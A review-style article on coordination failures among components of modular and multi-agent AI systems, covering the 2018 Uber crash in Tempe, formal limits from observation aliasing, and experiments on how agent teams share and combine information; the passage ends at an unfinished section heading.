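# Coordination failures among interacting components of modular AI systems

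## What modular AI systems are and when their components fail to coordinate

A modular AI system consists of components that engineers can develop, test or replace separately. A component is any part with its own inputs, outputs and task, such as a language model, a memory store, a search tool or a program that checks answers. It can also be an agent, which is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools and observes the outcome. A coordination failure occurs when each component's step is locally valid but the joint result breaks a requirement of the whole system. A step is locally valid if it is acceptable given the component's task and what the component could observe.

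Suppose a school asks an AI system to arrange a class trip to a museum on Thursday, and the system splits the job between two agents. The transport agent has the coach company's timetable and an instruction to book the cheapest coach, so it books one that arrives at 11:00. The museum agent has the museum's calendar and an instruction to book a guided tour. Tours are available at 10:00 and 14:00, and it books the one at 10:00, so the class arrives an hour after its tour has begun.

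Both bookings were valid within the local view of the agent that made them. A component's local view is everything it can observe when it acts, which was a timetable for one agent and a calendar for the other. The global state, the full condition of the system and its environment, included both bookings, but neither agent had access to it. The system lacked a coordination mechanism, meaning anything that makes components' actions fit together. A message giving the arrival time would have been enough. An orchestrator, a component that assigns work to other components and collects their results, would also have been enough if it had compared the two times before confirming.

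### What each component can observe

The smallest modular systems contain a single model. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes such a system as a model connected to a memory, a set of tools, a set of checkers and an environment. At step *t*, the system takes an observation *o* from the environment and retrieves relevant content *m* from memory. The model proposes an action from *o* and *m*, a checker validates the proposal, a tool carries it out, and the system updates its memory.

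The local view differs at every stage. Retrieval works from the observation and the stored records, before the model has formed a plan. The model has only what retrieval returned, so it can't use a relevant record that the search missed. In Xu's equations, the checker's input is the proposed action. Unless designers give it more information, a checker of that kind can reject a payment with a missing account number and still pass a well-formed payment to the wrong person. Every component works from an observation of the environment, and that observation may be out of date by the time the tool runs.

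*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents may be linked by a structured call, a message in ordinary language or a file that both read and write. Each model runs inside a harness, the code that assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and decides which of them take effect. An agent's local view is its context, which consists of its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its own tool calls. Even two agents that run the same model from the same specification have separate contexts. The report counts it as a risk factor that reasoning and decisions are scattered across these contexts, with no single record of the whole.

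Such teams are less common than the literature on them might suggest. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of companies and concluded that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was coding assistants, which start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents also interacted without planning when they served different employees but worked on the same documents, calendars or code. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains why more connections are likely. Departments automate separately, but a new employee needs a personnel record, a computer account and a salary, so the agents of three departments have to coordinate.

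Modular driving systems divide the work into a chain of three components. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction turns the list into paths that the objects may follow, though none of the components can observe where a pedestrian intends to go. Planning uses the predicted paths to set steering and speed. In the simplest version of this design, prediction has no access to the camera images, and planning has no information about whether a predicted path is based on a firm identification or one that changed a moment ago.

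### Three other ways to get a wrong result

Modular systems also fail because component errors accumulate. If six components are each right 97% of the time, independently of one another, all six are right only about 83% of the time (0.97⁶). More generally, if each of *n* steps is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, the whole chain is correct with probability at least *pⁿ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Ineliminable Anchor*). The task can succeed more often than this because a later step may repair an earlier error. But this kind of failure starts with a component's mistake, and its probability falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. In the school trip example, *p* was already 1, and more accurate agents would have booked the same coach and tour.

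Conflict differs from coordination failure in what the components are trying to achieve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscoordination" only for agents that have a mutual and clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. When agents with different goals fail to cooperate, the paper calls it conflict. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves are rivals, because their objectives are similar in form but not identical. Conflict can also arise inside one organisation, as it could if the transport agent's task were to spend as little as possible and the museum agent's were to fill the most popular tour. Coordination failure is broader than miscoordination in that it covers components with no objective, such as memory stores. It is narrower in that it requires a broken requirement and locally valid steps, whereas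 Hammond and colleagues count any shortfall from the best joint result.

An experiment in the same work shows a nearly pure coordination failure. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the fine-tuning. The models were old even then, so the rate is a poor guide to current systems, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as general capabilities improve. Still, the experiment isolates the cause well. Either rule clears the road if everyone follows it, but training each model to follow its own rule more closely made the pair worse at clearing a path.

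In an attack, someone outside the system wants it to fail. Xu mentions prompt injection, in which retrieved text contains instructions meant to redirect the system's tools. If a prankster had posted a false opening time on the museum's website, the class might have missed its tour in the same way, but the remedy would have been to distrust the website.

Coordination failures are hardest to distinguish from component errors, because the distinction depends on what a component's task includes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office, which is usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the booking agent's task was to fill gaps with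 sensible defaults, its step was locally valid and the failure lies in the handoff. If its task included asking about missing details, it made a mistake. Collections of recorded failures do not settle such cases. The MAST taxonomy, for example, sorts failures by other criteria.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the vehicle's data that the driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

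| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | stationary after each change, otherwise along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
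| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The pattern in the last column arose because prediction stopped using an object's tracking history, the positions it had already occupied, whenever perception changed the object's type. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system normally predicted an object's path from this history and the goal typical of its type, such as following a lane. An object reclassified as unknown had neither a usable history nor a goal, so the system treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the system predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

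The planning component's response was then reasonable given the data it received. At 1.5 seconds, the data showed a stationary object partly in the lane, and the system planned to steer around it. Three tenths of a second later, the object's predicted path lay fully in front of the car, and the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

Uber's driving system, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking and the operator could each in principle have braked the car. Uber had designed its system to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert when it began. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and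 slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

Volvo's emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for which braking command took priority if both systems sent one. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites an independent track test in which the same car model avoided a dummy or slowed sharply.

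Some of these failures were ordinary component faults. The perception system misidentified the woman throughout. The prediction system had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators had encountered such pedestrians. The operator was not watching the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

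Other parts of the failure arose between components. Discarding an object's history when its classification changes makes sense if a new classification usually means a new object, but the perception component kept changing its classifications. The system relied on the operator to brake in an emergency but did not alert the operator to one. The factory system was disabled because nobody had decided how the two systems should share the brakes. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

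Uber later changed how these components worked together. The prediction component now kept an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, Uber moved the added radars to another frequency, and Uber and Volvo agreed on priorities between the two braking systems. Uber also ended the one-second suppression. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But the revised software also identified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the repaired connections. The NTSB directed much of its criticism at Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators, and did not treat the crash as mainly a software design problem.

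### Older versions of the idea

By the early 1990s, telephone engineers called this problem feature interaction. Software had made it easy to add services to a telephone line, but services that worked alone could fail when combined. For example, a household might block calls from its telephone to a certain number. If someone in the house calls a friend whose line forwards calls to that number, the call still goes through, because the blocking feature checks only the number dialled and the forwarding feature works as the friend set it up.

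Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a general account of accidents around such cases. She treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system's controllers, human or automatic, together fail to enforce the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even when every controller works as designed. Two controllers may send incompatible commands to the same process, or each may leave a task to the other. The missing priority rule in the Volvo's brake module is a problem of the first type. The companies avoided it by switching one controller off. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents and conclude that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

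Components can fail to coordinate when none of them can observe what the right action depends on, when one has information that another needs, or when several change the same shared state at once. A system can also violate a safety requirement that each of its components satisfies.

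## When no component can see what the right action depends on

Observation aliasing occurs when two or more situations look the same to every component but require different actions. Suppose a coach company sends a school the message "Your pick-up point has changed." The coach could be at the north gate, at the south gate or in the car park, and the system must send the class to one of them. The message is the same in all three cases, and no component has any other information about the coach. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) works out when aliasing makes a reliable policy impossible and how well a system can do by guessing.

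### The condition for always acting validly

Let *x* stand for a situation, meaning one possible global state. The valid actions in that situation form a set *C(x)*, and *Ω(x)* is everything the components jointly observe there. A policy *π* chooses an action from the observation alone, so in situation *x* it chooses *π(Ω(x))*. The policy is always valid if *π(Ω(x))* ∈ *C(x)* for every *x*. By Heng's Theorem 2.1, such a policy exists if and only if, for every observation *y*,

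⋂ *C(x)* ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all *x* with *Ω(x)* = *y*.

In words, all the situations that could lie behind an observation must share at least one valid action.

To prove this, suppose an always-valid policy exists. On observation *y* it chooses a single action, which must be valid in every situation that produces *y*, so those situations share a valid action. Conversely, suppose the situations that produce each observation share a valid action. Choosing one shared action for each observation gives an always-valid policy.

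For the message about the coach, the three sets of valid actions are {north gate}, {south gate} and {car park}. They have no member in common, so no policy is always valid. If the class could also wait in the hall until the driver came to find it, that action would belong to all three sets, and always waiting would be a valid policy, though the class would leave late. Similarly, a driving system cannot observe whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross, but slowing down is usually acceptable in either case. Missing information makes failure unavoidable only if no cautious action is valid in every possible situation. If actions close to the best are also accepted, always avoiding failure still requires a single action that is close to the best in every situation.

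### Messages, votes and guesses

Adding agents does not remove the aliasing if they only talk to one another. Each first-round message depends only on what its sender observed, and each later message depends only on its sender's observations and the earlier messages. By induction, the whole conversation and the final action depend only on the joint observation *Ω(x)*. If two situations produce the same joint observation, the agents exchange the same messages and take the same action in both. This result, Heng's Corollary 2.2, holds for any number of agents, roles and rounds. It also covers longer reasoning by a single model, which still starts from the same observation.

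The corollary does not cover a phone call to the driver, because the driver's answer is a new observation. The result of a tool call is also a new observation, and it helps if it differs between the situations that need different actions. The corollary also does not apply if one agent already knows where the coach is. The joint observation then distinguishes the three cases, and the problem is to get the coach's location to the agent that needs it.

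The argument so far assumes that agents always respond to the same observation in the same way. Agents that choose at random can be right some of the time in every situation, but Theorem 2.3 gives a limit on how often. Suppose that *k* situations produce the same observation and that no action is valid in more than one of them. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the policy chooses a valid action in situation *i*. Because the observation is the same, the policy chooses each action with the same probability in all *k* situations. The sets of valid actions do not overlap, so *p₁* + … + *pₖ* is at most 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/*k* or less.

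With three pick-up points, *k* = 3, and three simple policies have these chances of success:

| Policy | Coach at north gate | Coach at south gate | Coach in car park | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the north gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose either gate with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose any of the three with equal probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row sums to 1, and the last policy reaches the limit. A majority vote among five agents cannot exceed that limit because the agents' votes have the same probabilities wherever the coach is, which makes the vote another way of choosing at random.

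A partial hint raises the limit. If the message also revealed whether the coach was at a gate, the system would always find the coach when it was in the car park but would have to guess between the two gates, so its worst-case success rate would be 1/2. The limit also rises when the same action works in more than one situation. If the class could reach the coach from two of the three meeting points, with a different pair for each position of the coach, a random choice would succeed 2/3 of the time.

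The 1/*k* limit applies to the worst case, or to the average if all *k* situations are equally likely. If the coach goes to the north gate on nine days out of ten, always choosing that gate works 90% of the time. The booking agent that assumed its traveller was an executive from head office relied on a similar regularity. Aliasing therefore matters most when no default is usually right, or when even a rare mistake is serious.

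### What a summary has to keep

Aliasing can also arise within a system, when one component's summary omits a distinction that another component needs. In the Tempe crash, the prediction component discarded a walking woman's earlier positions and labeled her "stationary" for the planning component, the same label it used for objects that were standing still.

Heng works out what a harness must store in order to check the actions that agents propose. Suppose a team of agents may run 20 commands in total, and the harness stores only whether any runs are left. A request for 5 runs is valid if 10 runs are left but invalid if 1 is left. The harness stores the same value in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the request is valid. It can safely accept only requests for a single run, which are valid whenever any runs are left. If the harness instead stores the number of runs left, it can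 check every request.

Proposition 2.4 states this in general terms, with *φ(x)* as the summary of situation *x* and *C(x)* as the set of actions valid in it. A harness that must never accept an invalid action can accept only actions that are valid in every situation with the same summary. It can judge every proposal correctly if and only if *φ(x)* = *φ(x′)* implies *C(x)* = *C(x′)*, meaning that situations with the same summary always have the same valid actions. This condition is stricter than the one for an always-valid policy, which needs only one valid action shared by all situations with the same summary.

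The summary can still be much smaller than the global state. Which agent used which run does not affect whether the next request is valid, so the harness can discard that information. The summary may also have to support later decisions, though. If agents could request only one run at a time, "some runs left" would be enough to judge the next request. But after granting it, the harness would have to check again whether any runs remained. Finding the smallest adequate summary is computationally hard in general, although a designer can often find an adequate one.

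### An experiment with a hidden event

Heng's Study I compares the effects of more reasoning and more information. Each task contained a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed and reapplied changes to a shared parameter. The language model gpt-6-sol had to name the current head, which is the revision the next change must build on. The last event was one of three operations, each leaving a different head. Heng showed the model this event in one version of the task and redacted it in the other, so the redacted prompt was identical for all three possible heads. Heng fixed 40 such pairs before running the scored trials.

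| Condition | Correct with last event visible | Correct with last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| High reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Planner and verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Tool that could not reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
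| Tool that could read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current head | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

One majority vote is missing because of a technical error. Guessing among the three heads would give about 13 correct answers out of 40, and none of the first six conditions did significantly better. Guessing would match or exceed even the best result, 17, about 14% of the time. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden, close to the actual chance of a correct guess.

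The perfect score in the last row is less informative than it looks, because the added sentence gave the model the answer it had to supply. The tool that could read any event is a better test, because the model had to find the missing event and work out the head from it.

No model can be reliably right in three situations that give it the same prompt but require different answers. The proof of this theorem needs no data, so the experiment could not have refuted it. The experiment did show that the model could do the task, which it did perfectly when the event was visible, so missing information explains the failures. But the task excluded any cautious answer that would have been valid for all three heads, and many real systems have one, such as asking a person.

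In a companion study, Heng ran 80 new tasks of the same kind on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved every task when a sentence named the head. Without that sentence, Opus solved between 13 and 21 tasks and Haiku between 0 and 6, depending on the condition, while guessing among the three heads would have solved about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the head as it had been before the hidden event. This was always wrong, because every possible event changed the head. A model with an unsuitable default can therefore score well below the 1/*k* ceiling.

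*Global Coherence* is a preprint by a single author, Heng, at the company Tote AI. Its code and run records had yet to be released, and the only replication appears to be Heng's own companion study. These limits matter little for the theorems, because readers can check the proofs, but they apply to all of the paper's experiments.

### Precedents in robotics and distributed computing

The central idea is much older than Heng's paper. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, it is called perceptual aliasing. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) traces the problem to a 1991 paper by Whitehead and Ballard. For example, a robot's sensors might give the same reading in two corridors, although the robot should turn left in one and right in the other. *Perseus* (2011) concludes that an agent in such an environment needs some form of memory. If the robot took different routes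 to the two corridors, it can tell them apart by remembering what it observed on the way.

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, use the same idea to prove that some problems have no solution. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls the indistinguishability argument the main tool for such proofs. The argument is that a process with the same input in two executions of a program behaves the same way in both, whatever algorithm it runs.

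Some of these proofs do more than compare two identical views. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), an account of work by the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and her collaborators, describes a chain of executions in which the working processes must decide 0 at one end and 1 at the other. For each pair of neighboring executions, at least one working process cannot tell them apart, so it makes the same decision in both. The other working processes must agree with it, so the decision stays the same along the whole chain, which contradicts the requirement that the two ends differ. The proof works even if every process can distinguish one end from the other.

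Moses's principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) is especially close to Heng's theorem. It states that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary. *Silence* (2018) defines knowledge this way: a process knows a fact if the fact is true in every execution the process cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the condition is that the chosen action is valid, then an agent that always acts validly must choose actions that are valid in every situation it cannot distinguish from the real one. This gives one direction of Theorem 2.1, and the other only requires choosing such an action for each observation.

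Heng acknowledges these precedents and claims novelty for the formulation in terms of valid actions, the exact limits on guessing and the application to agents. The theorem helps diagnose failures in agent systems, but its central condition is a modest extension of what theorists already knew.

### How often the information is really missing

A failure is unavoidable in this sense only if no component could have obtained the missing fact, even by using a tool available to the system. Published failure analyses rarely apply this test, but several record whether the acting agent had the information. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, distinguishes insufficient context from "context miss", in which an agent claims that available information is missing or fails to use it.

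*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sampled failed runs of an agent based on GPT-5-mini, 30 from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and 30 from AppWorld, which has tasks across nine everyday applications. The agent never acquired the information it needed in 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures. In another 20 ALFWorld failures and 10 AppWorld failures, it acted against needed information that was already in its context.

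Even in the first group, the agent repeatedly failed to look for the information it needed. When asked to delete a payment card from all applications, it deleted the card from one and never checked the others. Its context did not show whether the other applications stored the card, but a query would have. Jiang and colleagues then added a prompt to explore first and a second agent that checked each proposed change against earlier observations and new queries. Completion of AppWorld's harder tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, which suggests that much of the missing information was available. However, the samples are small, and a language model labelled the AppWorld failures.

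Larger studies measure this less precisely. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, covers 2,096 failed runs by six systems. The most common problem, at 30.2%, was missing or unassembled information, but this category combines facts an assistant lacked with facts it failed to put together. An assistant that had used up its direct inspections could still have found some of the missing facts by comparing records.

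The proportion also varies with the type of question. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested Nous, a memory system for agents, and found that the relevant information was absent from the model's context in 29 of 312 failures on questions that depend on a single fact, and in 35 of 56 failures on open-domain questions. The missing information may still have been in the memory store, so these figures are at most an upper limit on unavoidable failures.

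None of these studies measures how common unavoidable aliasing is. It is probably rare in benchmarks, because their designers usually make sure the tasks can be solved. Tasks in deployed systems may not be solvable, because a company may never have recorded the fact an agent needs.

Experiments with teams of agents support the practical advice that follows from the corollary. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared different team designs on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require several facts, giving agents access to retrieval reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. This is not a clean test of the theorem, because the models may have learned some of the answers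 in training.

Even with retrieval, more than a third of the debates failed. Across all 3,211 failed debates that Pitre and colleagues analysed, agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% and had trouble reaching agreement in 83.4%. In some, an agent had already given the correct answer and the group abandoned it.

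## When one component has the information and another needs it

In the school trip example, the transport agent had the coach's arrival time and the museum agent needed it. Together, the system's components had enough information to book the right tour, so this was not a case of aliasing. But the arrival time had to pass through four steps to affect the museum booking, and a system can lose a fact at any of them.

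The transport agent first has to identify the arrival time as information another component needs. It could miss this because its timetable also lists prices, seats and stops, and its own task depends mainly on the price. It then has to send the time, not just report that it has booked a coach for Thursday. The time also has to reach the museum agent intact, which won't happen if an orchestrator shortens "arrives at 11:00" to "arrives in the morning". Finally, the museum agent has to use the time. Even with "11:00" in its context, it might book the 10:00 tour because it had already selected that tour before the message came.

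There is little evidence on the third step. Reid and colleagues describe small errors that build up as a message passes along a chain of agents. They also describe agents that invent missing details or read an instruction not to do something as an instruction to do it. But experiments on teams of agents tend to deliver messages word for word, so they mostly measure losses at the other three steps.

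### What a message has to contain

A message can be accurate and still leave out everything the recipient needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking a delivery. One observes which type of connector the customer ordered, and the other observes which type the shop delivered. There are two possible types, each equally likely to have been ordered and, independently, to have been delivered. If the agents exchange their observations, they can tell whether the delivery was correct. If they instead exchange their estimates of the chance that it was correct, both report 50% whatever they observed, so neither gets the information it needs.

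Chu and Shen measure this kind of loss with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let *Y* be the answer, *S* the information all agents share, *U* their private evidence and *P* the exact probabilities they would report. The lowest expected penalty for a reader who has *S* and some further information *Z* is the conditional entropy *H(Y | S, Z)*. The cost of sending probabilities in place of evidence is therefore

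Δ = *H(Y | S, P)* − *H(Y | S, U)*.

For the connectors, the first term is log 2 and the second is zero, so the loss Δ is log 2. This is one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In other cases Δ is zero, for example when several sensors make independent errors about a machine's state. A reader can then work out the right joint probability from their separate estimates, provided it counts their shared evidence only once.

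Three small models were each tested on 60 orders, which also involved capacities and temperatures. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers with each model, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Two of the models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

Choosing what to send is harder when the sender doesn't have the question. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a repair manual with *K* yes-or-no entries and the other had an error code. If the agent with the manual must send first, its message needs a number of bits proportional to *K* for the answer to be reliable. If the other agent sends the code first, the code takes about log₂ *K* bits and the reply takes one. With 64 entries, that is 7 bits in total.

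When delivered messages were limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), two models from the Qwen3.5 family answered all 100 questions correctly if the error code came first and 74 if the manual's contents came first. Asking first was no better than sending everything when the agent packed a table of up to 64 entries into a compact encoding. Asking first also works only if the agent includes the error code in its request, and a smaller Gemma model left it out of 32 of 50 requests.

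In the same study, the larger Qwen model sometimes failed at the last step. It received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When Chu and Shen let it reason for longer about the same prompts, it answered all 25 correctly.

### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists have studied groups with divided information since the 1980s, using a design called the hidden profile. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has, without being told which are which. The shared facts favour a wrong option, but all the facts together support the right one. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that these groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unique ones. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

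Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for teams of language models. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency:

| Destination | Facts that all four agents have | Facts that only one agent has |
|---|---|---|
| West City | reached by a bridge over the river; hotels ready with supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water. |
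| East Town | reached by a tunnel; offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the truck. |
| North Hill | reached by a driveway and walking trails; a mudslide blocks the trails; the school lacks privacy | none |

North Hill looks worst from the shared facts alone. The high river and the release of water together rule out the bridge, though neither does on its own. The truck and the fire rule out the tunnel in the same way, which leaves North Hill. An agent therefore has to mention a fact whose importance it can't yet judge.

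Li and colleagues first compared people with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. When the facts were divided among them, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had all the facts from the start. Discussion thus closed about half of the gap between divided and full information for people, and about a third of it for the model.

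Across the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, teams with divided information averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The models differed widely, with Gemini-2.5-Pro reaching 67.1% and GPT-5-Nano gaining nothing from discussion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved with full information and rarely with divided information. This selection probably raised the single-agent scores, especially for GPT-4.1. But they did not select tasks based on how teams performed after discussion, so the filter can't by itself explain why discussion helped so little.

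Li and colleagues reran 18 of the tasks and made every agent's first message include all the information that agent had. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could nearly always combine the facts once they were in the conversation, so most of the earlier errors came from facts that agents never sent. The experiment cannot show whether the agents had noticed that those facts mattered. The improvement may also be smaller on the whole benchmark, where Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% without help.

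Telling agents to share all their information was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks to only 46.7%. With longer discussions, accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. GPT-4.1 did better with a more structured discussion, reaching 80.0% on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted.

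### Facts buried in documents

HiddenBench gives each agent a short list of facts. In most workplaces an agent would have to find the relevant fact in a contract or a set of accounts before it could send it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, separate these two problems using questions from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. For each question they identify a minimal set of pivotal facts, meaning that the whole set supports the right decision but no smaller part of it is enough. They then compare three conditions:

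- A single model receives all the pivotal facts.
- Each member of a team receives one pivotal fact, and a coordinator questions the members and decides.
- Each member receives documents that contain its fact, and the team proceeds in the same way.

Averaged over eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower in the second condition than in the first, and a further 19.9 points lower in the third. Park and colleagues call the first drop the communication gap and the second the retrieval gap. The retrieval gap mainly reflects the noticing step. The communication gap combines failures to send a fact with failures to use it, and may also partly reflect limits on message length, which do not affect a single model. In a separate test on two sets of legal questions, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with a limit of 32 tokens per message and 78.6% with a limit of 128.

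Members left some facts unsent because the coordinator asked for too little. On the finance questions, teams did better when members spoke in turn than when a coordinator questioned them. The gap was 17.8 points when each member had one pivotal fact, and 31.4 points when one member had all but one of them. That well-informed member almost always spoke, but the coordinator's question might cover only some of its facts. Park and colleagues then added the topics of the member's facts to the question and instructed it to report on each, which removed most of the increase in the gap.

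Irrelevant messages also did harm. In 44 tax problems, some team members had source documents but no pivotal fact, and all members sent their messages at the same time. These teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted the messages from members without pivotal facts and asked for a new decision, success rose to 68.9%. The other members' pivotal facts were in the conversation both times, so the decision-maker had received them but failed to use them properly. The experiment does not show whether the extra messages distracted it, contradicted the facts or made the conversation too long.

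Training results also point to the conversation as the weak spot. Park and colleagues trained a small model with rewards that depended only on the quality of the final decision. On 40 problems, they then had the original and trained models each make final decisions from the other's conversations. Using the trained model's conversations raised scores by about 7 points on average, while replacing only the final decision-maker made no significant difference.

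### Computing an answer from many pieces

In some tasks all the data is relevant, and the difficulty is in combining it. The simplest example in *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is finding the largest number in a list split among the agents. Each agent can find the largest number in its own part, and one agent can collect the results. Harder tasks require exchanges between neighbours, as when calculating running totals, or among all agents, as when sorting the whole list.

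Liu and colleagues tested 54 configurations, combining six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three open-weight models, and three ways to communicate (private messages, broadcasts and shared files). Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so larger teams also had larger problems to solve. Each configuration attempted each of 30 tasks once. For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%, and the other two averaged 16.9% and 8.2%. The table gives the success rates of GPT-OSS-120B.

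| Type of task | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect results in one place | 96.7% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Exchange with neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| Exchange with everyone | 80.0% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The agents often found a sensible way to organise their messages. When looking for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to Agent 0 without being told to. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to integrate what they receive. One of their main arguments is that DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88.0% partial credit on the simplest tasks but succeeded on only 62.0% of them. However, these tasks gave partial credit for answers that were close to correct. An agent that has heard from only some of the others can still estimate an average closely, so a close answer does not show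 that it had all the data.

The results for individual runs are more mixed. The most common failure, in 37.2% of runs, was submitting an answer before enough data had arrived. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In 29.9% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6% an agent had received all the data but calculated wrongly. A run could have more than one of these problems. Only the last group clearly consists of failures to use information that had arrived, and many of those are ordinary component errors. Agents that submitted too soon had instead misjudged whether they had enough information to answer.

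### Two coding agents and one merge

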